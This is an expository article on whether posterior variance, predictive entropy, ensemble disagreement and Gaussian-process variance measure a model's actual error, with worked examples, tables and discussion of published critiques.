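# Posterior variance and predictive entropy as measures of model ignorance under inductive bias

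## What posterior variance and predictive entropy measure

Posterior variance and predictive entropy express how uncertain a statistical model's prediction is. Many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, so a learner can keep a collection of them instead of only the best one. Both quantities describe how much the collection's predictions vary at a given input. Engineers use them to decide when a classifier should pass a case to a person, or which new examples are worth paying to label. They tend to read a large value as a sign that the model has not learned the answer and a small value as a sign that it has. Whether that reading is justified depends on what the two quantities measure.

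### The parts of a prediction problem

In supervised learning, a learner receives pairs of inputs and outcomes and must predict the outcome $y$ at a new input $x$. Outcomes usually depend partly on chance. For example, two houses with the same floor area on the same street can sell for different prices. The learner can at best find the mean outcome at each input or, if the outcome is a class such as "cat" or "dog", the probability of each class. This target is called the true function, written $f^*(x)$. Noise is the variation in the outcome that remains once $f^*(x)$ is known. The amount of noise depends on which features the input includes. *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) gives an example of two classes that overlap when the learner sees only one feature but can be separated when it sees a second.

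Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true function. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast tossing a coin with asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may give even odds in both cases but can look up the word in a dictionary, while nothing settles the toss in advance.

The learner chooses from a hypothesis class, the set of functions that its model can represent: all straight lines, say, or all functions that a particular neural network can compute as its weights vary. Write $\theta$ for the parameters that pick out one member. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior $p(\theta)$, a probability distribution over the members before any data arrive, and turns it into a posterior by weighting each member by how probable it makes the data $D$:

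$$p(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta).$$

Suppose a coin has an unknown chance of heads $\theta$, with a uniform prior on $[0, 1]$. The prior variance of $\theta$ is 1/12, or about 0.083. The posterior variance is 0.017 after seven heads in ten tosses, and 0.0002 after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. For a model that takes inputs, each parameter value $\theta$ gives a function value $f_\theta(x)$, and the posterior variance at $x$ is the variance of $f_\theta(x)$ over the posterior on $\theta$.

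To predict an outcome, the learner averages the predictions of all members, each weighted by its posterior probability. The result is the predictive distribution,

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta .$$

Averaging hides the difference between the unknown coin and a coin known to be fair, because the predictive probability of heads before the first toss is 1/2 for both. Hüllermeier and Waegeman recall that the statistician Ronald Fisher had already insisted on distinguishing between not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal.

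Data alone never single out a function, so every learner also needs an inductive bias, which is everything besides the data that makes it prefer some functions to others. This includes the prior, the architecture, the training procedure and any regularisation (penalties or other devices that keep a model from fitting the data too closely). Inductive bias directly affects the reported uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a learner that must enclose the positive examples in a rectangle. If the hypothesis class contains only rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, every rectangle that fits the data gives the same answer at two of three query points. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, the answers conflict at all three. The data are the same in both cases, so the restricted learner's extra certainty comes from its assumptions.

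### Two ways of splitting the total

For a numerical outcome, let model $\theta$ predict a mean $f_\theta(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma^2_\theta(x)$. An outcome drawn from the predictive distribution can land away from the overall average because the model behind it has a mean that lies elsewhere, or because the outcome strays from that model's mean. When one squares the deviation and averages, the cross-term vanishes and the two contributions add:

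$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\sigma^2_\theta(x)\big]}_{\text{average noise variance}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[f_\theta(x)\big]}_{\text{variance of the means}}.$$

The posterior variance is the variance of the models' mean predictions. Suppose two equally plausible models forecast 10 and 14 degrees, each with noise variance 1. The posterior variance is 4, so the total variance is 1 + 4 = 5. Two models that both forecast 12 degrees with noise variance 5 have the same total variance but a posterior variance of 0. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, describe this split as the usual one in regression, with the noise variance as the aleatoric estimate and the posterior variance as the epistemic one.

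Classification normally uses entropy instead. The entropy of a distribution over classes is $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$. With the natural logarithm its unit is the nat, and an even two-way choice has entropy $\ln 2\approx 0.693$. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction $\bar p=\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]$, and it splits as

$$H(\bar p)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{average entropy}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,\bar p)\big]}_{\text{mutual-information term}}.$$

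Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k p_k\ln(p_k/q_k)$, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The mutual-information term is therefore the average divergence of each model's prediction from the average prediction. It is zero when all models agree.

Two equally plausible models might assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to a positive outcome, while another two both assign 0.5.

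| | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Mutual-information term | 0.368 | 0 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average noise variance | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the means | 0.16 | 0 |

Predictive entropy is the same in both columns, so only the split distinguishes ignorance from a coin known to be fair. The value 0.368 is also the expected gain in knowledge about which model is right. Before an outcome arrives, the 0.9 and 0.1 models are equally probable, which gives an uncertainty of 0.693 nats. A positive outcome moves the odds to nine to one in favor of the 0.9 model, and a negative outcome moves them to nine to one in favor of the 0.1 model. Either way, the uncertainty falls by 0.368 nats to 0.325. In the second column, the models make the same prediction,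 so an outcome gives no information about which is right.

### Where the plausible models come from

The coin's posterior can be written in one line, but nobody can exactly compute the posterior over the millions of weights in a neural network, so practitioners use substitutes. A Bayesian neural network approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, often a Gaussian, and samples sets of weights from it. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training; if the user leaves it on at prediction time, each pass through the network gives a slightly different prediction. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. All three methods give the user a finite list of predictions, and plain averages over that list replace the averages in the formulas above.

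Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, put the usual size of a deep ensemble at five to ten networks, few enough to miss whole regions of less probable models. It is also unclear what an ensemble samples. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that disagreement in an ensemble follows the training procedure more than the mutual-information term it is supposed to estimate.

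### The dispute over the mutual-information term

Researchers had earlier used the term in active learning, the practice of choosing which examples to label next, to measure how much they would learn about the parameters from a new label, as in the calculation with 0.9 and 0.1. Its use as a general measure of epistemic uncertainty spread after 2016, and Wimmer and colleagues objected to that use. They listed properties that such a measure should have. It should be largest when the learner's distribution over class probabilities is uniform, since that conventionally represents complete ignorance. It should increase as the models spread out, and it should stay the same when the whole set of models shifts along the probability scale without changing shape.

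The term does fail to measure complete ignorance. With two classes and a uniform distribution over the probability $\theta$, Wimmer and colleagues obtain 0.28 bits (a bit is 0.693 nats). The term reaches its maximum of 1.00 bit when a learner puts half its belief on $\theta=0$ and half on $\theta=1$, even though that learner knows the outcome involves no chance. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the term measures "divergence or conflict" rather than ignorance. Variance fails in the same way, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman had noted. It is 1/12 for the uniform distribution and 1/4 for the two-point one.

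Sliding a uniform distribution of width 0.4 along the probability scale leaves its variance at 0.013 but changes the mutual-information term. Wimmer and colleagues report that this term is 0.04 bits on the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.08 on the interval from 0.45 to 0.85. Direct integration gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the term does change in their example, but by much less than they report. The change is substantial near the edge of the scale, where the interval from 0 to 0.4 gives 0.068. They also claim that the term can fail to grow when the models' predictions spread out, but this is false for a spread that leaves the average prediction unchanged. Because entropy is concave, such a spread lowers the average entropy of the predictions while the entropy of the average prediction stays the same, so the mutual-information term must rise.

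They also ran experiments on image classifiers, mostly with ensembles of ten networks. In three of four settings, the average entropy, which is supposed to reflect noise in the data, started high and fell as the training set grew. This counts against treating it as a property of the data. The experiments are weaker evidence about the mutual-information term, because nobody knew the correct epistemic value for those images and the researchers compared the results with what they expected to see.

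Two later papers argue that the properties are the wrong starting point. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, begin with a decision and a loss function, and define uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve under the model's predictions. Squared error yields variance and logarithmic loss yields entropy, so people with different losses should use different measures. The 2024 account still does not support the common reading, because it treats the mutual-information term as only an estimate of how far predictive entropy would fall with unlimited further data, and that estimate can be badly wrong.

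Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply to each of the listed properties. Logarithmic loss measures distance on a scale close to log-odds, where the step from 0.95 to 0.99 is about ten times as long as the one from 0.50 to 0.54. Under that loss, the term is therefore expected to change when the models' probabilities shift towards 0 or 1. The two-point distribution scores highest because both of its models lie as far from their average as probabilities allow. On this view, Wimmer and colleagues are really objecting to logarithmic loss.

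The reply explains well why the number behaves as it does. It is less useful to someone who wants to measure ignorance and has no particular reason to use logarithmic loss, since a learner that has ruled out everything except 0 and 1 still gets the highest score. Practice has changed little. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) calls the entropy-based measures the most common ones in classification despite the criticism, and *probly* (2026), which presents a software library, still describes the split as standard. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) instead works class by class, and with squared error its terms are the variances in the table above. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) divides each class's variance by its mean probability and halves the sum, which gives 0.32 for the models 0.9 and 0.1.

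### Disagreement and distance from the truth

All of these measures have one feature in common that the dispute over axioms leaves untouched. A user can compute them without knowing the true function. The decomposition by Alamri and colleagues makes the omission visible, because it compares the models with the true class probabilities $p^*$:

$$-\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_k p_{\theta,k}\ln p^*_k\Big]=\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p^*)+\text{mutual-information term}+\text{average entropy}.$$

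If the true probability of a positive outcome is 0.9, the first term on the right is 0.511 for both pairs of models in the table, since both average to 0.5. The mutual-information term is 0.368 for the pair that disagrees and 0 for the pair that agrees, although the two pairs' averaged predictions are equally wrong. Alamri and colleagues treat the first term as a check against reality that only an oracle could perform, not as part of uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the expected deviation from the truth, so it includes systematic error shared by all the models. By contrast, *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) accepts that, under its own measures, the more confident of two agents has the lower epistemic uncertainty, however badly calibrated its predictions are.

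Posterior variance, ensemble variance and the mutual-information term all measure spread, which is how far plausible models lie from each other. Someone deciding whether to trust a prediction wants to know how far the models lie from $f^*(x)$, and can infer this from the spread only if the two distances are related.

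## When spread equals expected error

Spread equals expected error when the truth behaves like one more draw from the learner's collection of models. This is true of a Bayesian learner if its assumptions correctly describe how the truth and the data were generated. It is not guaranteed for neural networks trained from different random starting points, but experiments have found a version of the equality in image classifiers, along with cases where it fails.

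### A truth that comes from the prior

Suppose nature picks the true function at random from the learner's own prior and then produces outcomes exactly as the likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$ assumes. Bayes' rule then gives the actual probability of each candidate truth once the data are in, so $f^*(x)$ has the same distribution as a function value sampled from the posterior. Write $m(x)$ for the posterior mean. It follows that

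$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*(x)-m(x))^2\mid D\big]=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(f_\theta(x)-m(x))^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[f_\theta(x)\big].$$

The first step replaces the truth with a posterior sample, which the assumption permits, and the second uses the definition of variance. A learner that predicts with one sampled function instead of the mean has twice this expected squared error, because the sample and the truth vary independently around $m(x)$.

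The same substitution works for entropy. If the true class probabilities $p^*$ are a posterior sample, they can replace $p_\theta$ in the mutual-information term. The term then equals the expected value of $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,\bar p)$, the divergence of the true probabilities from the learner's averaged prediction.

The equality between spread and expected error depends on the assumption that the true function is drawn from the model's prior. In practice, the true function need not come from that prior, and a user cares about the model's error on that one function.

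### One fixed truth

Suppose a learner estimates a single number $f$, with prior $N(0,1)$, from four observations, each equal to $f$ plus noise of variance 1. Precisions (inverse variances) add, so the posterior precision is 1 + 4 = 5 and the posterior variance is 0.2. The posterior mean is $0.8\,\bar y$, where $\bar y$ is the average of the observations, so the prior moves the estimate a fifth of the way from $\bar y$ to zero.

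If $f$ is fixed and we collect the four observations repeatedly, their average $\bar y$ has variance 1/4. Multiplying $\bar y$ by 0.8 gives an estimate with variance 0.64/4 = 0.16. It also shifts the estimate towards zero, by $-0.2f$ on average, which adds $0.04f^2$ to the mean squared error, for a total of $0.16+0.04f^2$.

| True $f$ | Mean squared error | Posterior variance | Coverage of the 95% interval |
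|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 88% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.2 | 38% |

Under the prior, $f^2$ averages to 1, so the error averages to 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, which equals the posterior variance. The variance is larger than the error for truths within 1 of zero and smaller for truths farther away. It is much smaller than the error for truths at least 5 away from zero, but the prior gives such truths less than a one-in-a-million chance, so they hardly affect the average.

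The posterior variance also does not indicate when the data are far from what the learner expected, because its formula contains only the prior variance, the assumed noise and the number of observations. An average of 5 would lie about 4.5 standard deviations from the expected value, but the posterior variance would still be 0.2.

In this example, the ratio of mean squared error to posterior variance approaches 1 as the number of observations grows. With $n$ observations, the posterior variance is $1/(n+1)$ and the mean squared error is $(n+f^2)/(n+1)^2$. For $f=5$, the ratio is 5.8 after four observations and 1.24 after 100.

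Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove a result about large samples for classifiers. They assume that the hypothesis class contains the true class probabilities, that the prior does not rule them out, and that the model is smooth and has identifiable parameters. The mutual-information term then approaches

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_k\frac{\sigma_k^2}{p^*_k(x)},$$

where $\sigma_k^2/n$ is approximately the variance that the fitted probability of class $k$ would show if someone collected the data afresh and refitted the model each time. For a coin the expression reduces to $1/(2n)$ whatever the chance of heads, or 0.0005 nats after 1,000 tosses. Expanding the divergence between true and fitted probabilities to second order gives the same expression for its expected value. With enough data, then, the match holds for a fixed truth and a poorly chosen prior. It still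 needs a hypothesis class that contains the truth, and more data cannot supply that.

### The ensemble identity

Ensembles obey an identity that needs no assumptions at all. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published it in 1995. For members $f_1,\dots,f_M$ with average $\bar f$,

$$(\bar f-f^*)^2=\frac1M\sum_i(f_i-f^*)^2-\frac1M\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2 .$$

The squared error of the members' average prediction equals the members' average squared error minus their spread. This follows from writing each member's error as $(f_i-\bar f)+(\bar f-f^*)$, squaring it, and averaging over the members. The cross-term vanishes because the deviations from $\bar f$ sum to zero.

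If an ensemble's three members predict 2, 3 and 4, their average is 3 and their spread is 2/3, or about 0.67. If the truth is 3, the members' average squared error is also 0.67 and the ensemble's squared error is 0. If the truth is 10, the members' squared errors are 64, 49 and 36, which average 49.67, and the ensemble's squared error is 49. The spread is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the truth, $f^*$.

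Because of the minus sign, among ensembles whose members have the same average error, the one whose members disagree most has the most accurate average prediction. This is why engineers try to make ensemble members diverse. Estimating the ensemble's error from its spread also requires the members' average error, which depends on the true values.

The correlation between the members' errors determines how the total divides. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives the division for panels of judge models that score answers. If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the expected spread is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(M-1)/M$. By the identity, the rest of $\sigma^2$ is the expected squared error of the average. With five members and $\sigma^2=1$, independent errors give a spread of 0.8 and an ensemble error of 0.2. At a correlation of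 0.9, the spread drops to 0.08 and the ensemble error rises to 0.92, so a user who looked only at the spread would think the second panel was better.

The Bayesian case fits the same formula. When the members and the truth are all independent samples from one posterior with variance $V$, each error $f_i-f^*$ has variance $2V$, and any two errors have covariance $V$ because they share the same $f^*$, so their correlation is one half. In a large ensemble, the spread and the expected squared error of the average prediction then both equal $V$. If the correlation is lower, the spread overestimates the error, and if it is higher, the spread underestimates it. The correlation can't be determined from the members' predictions alone, because an error they all share doesn't change the differences between them.

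Networks trained in the ordinary way may disagree less than posterior samples would. Young describes a problem in which the chance of a positive outcome is either $\varepsilon$ or $1-\varepsilon$, with even odds on which. Posterior samples would split between the two values and give the correct mutual-information term, which is 0.368 nats for $\varepsilon=0.1$. Networks trained to the minimum of logarithmic loss all predict 0.5, because hedging minimises that loss, so they show no disagreement even though the correct value is still unknown.

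### Two training runs and the test error

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same architecture twice on the same images, changing only the random seed. They ran both networks on unlabeled test images and counted how often the predicted classes differed. This disagreement rate was surprisingly close to the test error, the fraction of test images that a single network gets wrong.

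The disagreement rate need not equal the error rate. If two networks each err on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the images, they can disagree on any fraction from 0, when they make identical mistakes, to $2\epsilon$, when they never err on the same image. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal had reported in 2020 that networks trained on separate datasets disagree at a rate close to $\epsilon$. One would expect two networks trained on the same data to disagree much less.

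The main experiments used variants of a residual network, a standard image classifier. Nearly all of them were trained until they fitted the training set perfectly. The numbers below are averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
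| Data and initial weights | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.044 |
| Data only | 0.341 | 0.354 | 0.049 |
| Initial weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.098 |
| Order of the data only | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.101 |

When both runs used the same training images, disagreement was about a tenth lower than the test error. Across many training settings, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement. Disagreement also changed with the error when the researchers varied the network's width or the batch size, with an $R^2$ generally above 0.85. Some of that correlation comes from the difference between networks trained with and without data augmentation (altered copies of the training images). Within each group, the $R^2$ was around 0.7.

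Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Imagine training very many networks and letting each cast one vote per image. For two classes, collect all the images on which a share $q$ of the networks votes for class 0. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an image with probability

$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q).$$

Calibration means that a fraction $q$ of these images belongs to class 0. A random network errs with probability $1-q$ on those images and with probability $q$ on the rest, so the error rate is again $2q(1-q)$. Since this holds for every $q$, the two rates are equal over the whole test set. Calibration has the form of the Bayesian assumption, because within each group the true labels have the same distribution as a randomly chosen network's vote.

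The equality holds on average over a group of images and can fail for every image in the group. Suppose 90% of the networks vote for class 0 on each image, and 90% of the images are class 0. The disagreement probability is then 0.18 on every image. The error probability is 0.1 on the class 0 images and 0.9 on the others, so it averages 0.18 but is not 0.18 on any image. Nakkiran and Bansal considered whether each image was either easy for all networks or a pure toss-up, which would make the two rates match image by image. Their data contradicted this. Many images showed more disagreement than error, many others showed less, and the differences nearly cancelled.

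With more than two classes, it is enough for the vote shares to match the observed frequencies after pooling the classes, which is a weaker form of calibration. The calibration error in the table measures departures from this match, and Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between test error and disagreement never exceeds that calibration error. The bound is loose, at three to four times the actual gap in each row.

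Calibration is also unnecessary for the disagreement rate to equal the test error. In one counterexample, an ensemble gives class 0 a vote share of 0.1 on half the images and 0.2 on the other half, so its disagreement rate is 0.25. If the true frequencies of class 0 are 0.25 and 0 respectively, the vote shares are miscalibrated on both halves, but the test error is also 0.25.

### What the calibration argument assumes

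Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, rewrote the argument in terms of probabilities and found that it doesn't depend on the individual networks, only on their average. If $\bar p_k$ is the share of votes for class $k$, the disagreement rate on an image is $1-\sum_k\bar p_k^2$. This is also the averaged model's expected error if its probabilities were correct. The theorem then amounts to saying that a calibrated model's expected error matches its actual error on average. It would also hold for a single calibrated network.

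On this view the disagreement rate resembles predictive entropy, since it mixes noise with differences between models. Without the voting rule, the quantity splits in the same way as the total variance of an outcome, summed here over the classes:

$$1-\sum_k\bar p_k^2=\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[1-\sum_k p_{\theta,k}^2\Big]+\sum_k\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[p_{\theta,k}\big].$$

Only the last term is spread. Jiang and colleagues assign all of each network's probability to its top class, which sets the first term to zero and attributes the entire total to differences between networks. Even a perfect match with test error would therefore not show that disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, because part of the test error may come from label noise.

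Kirsch and Gal mainly object that the method is circular. To rely on it, one must know that the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, and checking this requires labels, which could be used to measure the test error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version after seeing a draft of the critique, though they think it reasonable to assume calibration when the test data resemble the training data.

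Their own experiments show that disagreement can be far lower than test error when the test data differ from the training data. PACS is a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and then trained on the cartoons had a test error of 0.256 on the paintings and a disagreement rate of 0.253. Networks trained on the photographs had a test error of 0.67 on the cartoons but a disagreement rate of only 0.21. Someone without labels would have judged the networks trained on photographs to be safer, although their error rate was more than twice as high. Their calibration error was 1.07, and because test error and disagreement both lie between 0 and 1, the theorem allowed any gap between them.

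Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration stays constant within a dataset. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on its test set and on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source in the same ten classes. On both, calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, as it did on ImageNet and PACS. The guarantee is therefore weakest on the images that users worry about most. Yet test error kept rising almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between the two levelled off. Disagreement evidently tracks error more closely than the measured calibration can explain.

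Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, uses a stricter kind of calibration that groups inputs by the full distribution of the models' predictions and requires the frequency of positive outcomes in each group to equal the mean prediction. This holds exactly when the variance equals the expected squared distance between a sampled model's prediction and that frequency. The frequency is an average over the group, so it can differ from $f^*(x)$ for individual inputs. Suppose the true probability is 0.2 on half the inputs and 0.8 on the other half, and every model predicts 0.5 everywhere. Positive outcomes then occur half the time, so the condition holds with zero variance, even though every prediction differs from the true probability by 0.3.

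### Later findings

Calibration was an unexplained premise in the original argument, and Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, tried to do without it. They compared the internal features of 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that a few features occur in many images while most are rare. Images with fewer features were also easier to classify. In their simplified model, some images have a few common features, others have many rare ones, and networks learn features according to how often they occur. The equality follows from these frequencies. The model also predicts that certain changes to the data, such as merging classes or changing the mix of images, will break the equality. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes one such manipulation, which regroups images by how much blue they contain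 to change the ratio of rare to common features. On this account, the equality depends on natural image collections and the way networks learn them, so there is no reason to expect it in every kind of data. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that the work on disagreement still gives no conditions under which separately trained models will agree.

The training regime also matters. *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) notes that the original evidence came from networks with zero training error, which tend to be very confident. When confidence is low, as with a network trained on a tenth of ImageNet, counting how often two networks' top classes differ gives a very different result from comparing their predicted probabilities. Two networks that give a class probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 can count as fully disagreeing, even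 though their probabilities barely differ.

Jiang and colleagues also wondered why a single pair of networks suffices when their theorem concerns an average over all possible runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) offers a partial answer from 1,000 training runs on ImageNet. On the ordinary validation images, the runs' accuracies varied about as much as they would if every run had the same underlying error rate and made its mistakes independently. On shifted test sets they varied considerably more, so the runs did differ in quality. A single pair therefore represents the other runs reasonably well on the ordinary validation images, but less reliably on shifted test sets.

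For shifted data, researchers can estimate accuracy with a method that does not need disagreement to equal error. Across many models, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data often fall along a straight line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) explains that, when they do, the agreement rates of pairs of models fall along a line with the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an engineer can fit the agreement line and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on shifted data from its measured accuracy on familiar data. The method fails when accuracy does not follow a line, as on the medical image benchmark Camelyon-WILDS, and checking whether it does requires labels from the shifted data.

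Agreement can also rank models correctly while giving the wrong error level for all of them. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reported the rank correlation between agreement and actual performance on two shifted image datasets where ensembles were poorly calibrated. The correlation was 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.979 on RxRx1, although calibration was much worse on RxRx1. The ranking stays correct if disagreement understates every model's error by a similar amount. A correct ranking may be enough for choosing a model but not for deciding whether to trust it.

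The most relevant evidence on whether to trust a single prediction comes from *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (Chen, Lukasik and colleagues, 2023), which compared spread and error image by image. Chen and colleagues trained 20 networks on ImageNet, with different initial weights and resampled training sets, and more on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On correctly classified images, the spread was nearly proportional to the squared distance between the average prediction and the label. Regressions on a logarithmic scale gave an $R^2$ of at least 0.977 for four combinations of network and dataset. The pattern was clearer in larger networks and did not appear in the smallest ones. On misclassified images, the squared distance exceeded the spread, so the ensemble looked more certain than its error warranted. The study measured distance to the observed label, which is a single outcome, rather than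 to the true class probabilities. A user with a new, unlabelled image also cannot tell whether the ensemble has classified it correctly, and therefore whether the proportional relation applies.

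## How the prior and the inference method set the variance

When a neural network's variance understates its error, the cause may be the prior or the approximation to the exact posterior, and the two are hard to separate. Gaussian processes avoid this difficulty because their posterior has an exact formula, so any gap between variance and error comes from the model's assumptions.

### A variance that ignores the observed values

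A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The user specifies its mean, taken here to be zero, and its kernel $k(x,x')$, which is the prior covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

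which gives every value a prior variance of 1 and makes values at nearby inputs strongly correlated. The length scale $\ell$ determines how far the correlation reaches.

Suppose the learner has $n$ outcomes $y$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Let the matrix $K$ contain the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and let the vector $k_x$ contain those between the query $x$ and each training input. The posterior mean and variance are

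$$m(x)=k_x^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad v(x)=k(x,x)-k_x^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_x .$$

The outcomes $y$ appear in the posterior mean but not in the posterior variance, so if the kernel and the noise variance are fixed in advance, the posterior variance depends only on where the learner took its observations. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation* (Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) calls this "clearly undesirable", because two very different functions measured at the same inputs get intervals of the same width.

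With one noiseless observation at 0, a query at 0.5 and $\ell=1$, the correlation between the two function values is 0.88, so the posterior variance is $1-0.88^2=0.22$ and the standard deviation is 0.47. With $\ell=5$, the correlation is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.10. Neither standard deviation depends on whether the observed value was 0.3 or 30.

Here too, the posterior variance is the same whether or not the data contradict the prior. Suppose the learner observes 0 at input 0 and 3 at input 1. Under the prior with $\ell=5$, the difference between the two values has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the observed difference is 15 standard deviations from its prior mean. The posterior at 0.5 nevertheless has a standard deviation of only 0.007, around a mean of 1.51. With $\ell=1$, the same two observations give a standard deviation of 0.17, about 25 times as large.

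### The worst-case reading

The posterior standard deviation can also be interpreted without treating the true function as random. Each kernel defines a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which consists of weighted sums $g=\sum_i a_i\,k(\cdot,z_i)$ and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is $\|g\|^2=\sum_{i,j}a_ia_j\,k(z_i,z_j)$, which is large for functions that are large in magnitude or vary faster than the kernel favours. The space is called "reproducing" because the value of any member at $x$ equals its inner product with $k(\cdot,x)$.

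With noiseless data, the posterior mean is a weighted sum of observed values, $m(x)=\sum_i b_i(x)f^*(x_i)$. If the true function belongs to the space, its error is therefore the inner product of $f^*$ with $k(\cdot,x)-\sum_i b_i(x)\,k(\cdot,x_i)$. The norm of this second function works out to be exactly $\sqrt{v(x)}$. An inner product never exceeds the product of the two norms, so

$$|f^*(x)-m(x)|\;\le\;\|f^*\|\,\sqrt{v(x)} .$$

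No smaller factor would do, since the posterior standard deviation is the largest error that any function of norm 1 can produce at $x$.

The bound helps only if the norm is finite and known. Let the true function be the bump $f^*(x)=3\exp(-(x-1)^2/2)$, observed once at 0. Its value is 1.82 at 0 and 2.65 at 0.5.

| | $\ell=1$ | $\ell=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean at 0.5 | 1.61 | 1.81 |
| Error | 1.04 | 0.84 |
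| Posterior standard deviation | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Norm of the true function | 3 | infinite |
| Bound on the error | 1.41 | infinite |

With $\ell=1$, the error is more than twice the standard deviation but stays within the bound. With $\ell=5$, the prediction is slightly better, but the reported uncertainty is far worse, since the error is more than eight times the standard deviation. The bound gives no information in this case because the space for $\ell=5$ contains no bump this narrow.

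A user can compute the norm of the posterior mean, but this never exceeds the norm of the true function and may be much smaller. In the example with $\ell=1$, it is 1.82, while the true function's norm is 3. Putting 1.82 into the bound gives 0.86, which is below the actual error of 1.04.

This reading and the Bayesian one also apply to different functions. When the kernel's space is infinite-dimensional, a function drawn from the Gaussian process lies outside it with probability 1. Such functions have infinite norm, so the worst-case bound is vacuous for them, although the variance equals the expected squared error averaged over them. The bound is informative only for smoother functions, to which the prior gives probability zero.

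### Fitting the scale to the data

Practitioners seldom keep the kernel fixed. They usually estimate its parameters by maximum likelihood, which brings the observed values back into the variance. The simplest case multiplies the kernel by an unknown $s^2$. With noiseless data, this leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the variance by $s^2$, for which the maximum-likelihood estimate is

$$\hat s^2=\frac{y^{\top}K^{-1}y}{n}=\frac{\|m\|^2}{n}.$$

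For the values 0 and 3 with $\ell=5$, the estimate of $s$ is 10.7, which raises the standard deviation at 0.5 from 0.007 to 0.076. With $\ell=1$, fitting the scale raises it from 0.17 to 0.47, so the standard deviations under the two kernels still differ by a factor of six. Fitting the scale can partly compensate for a mismatch between data and kernel, but the result still depends on the assumed correlation length.

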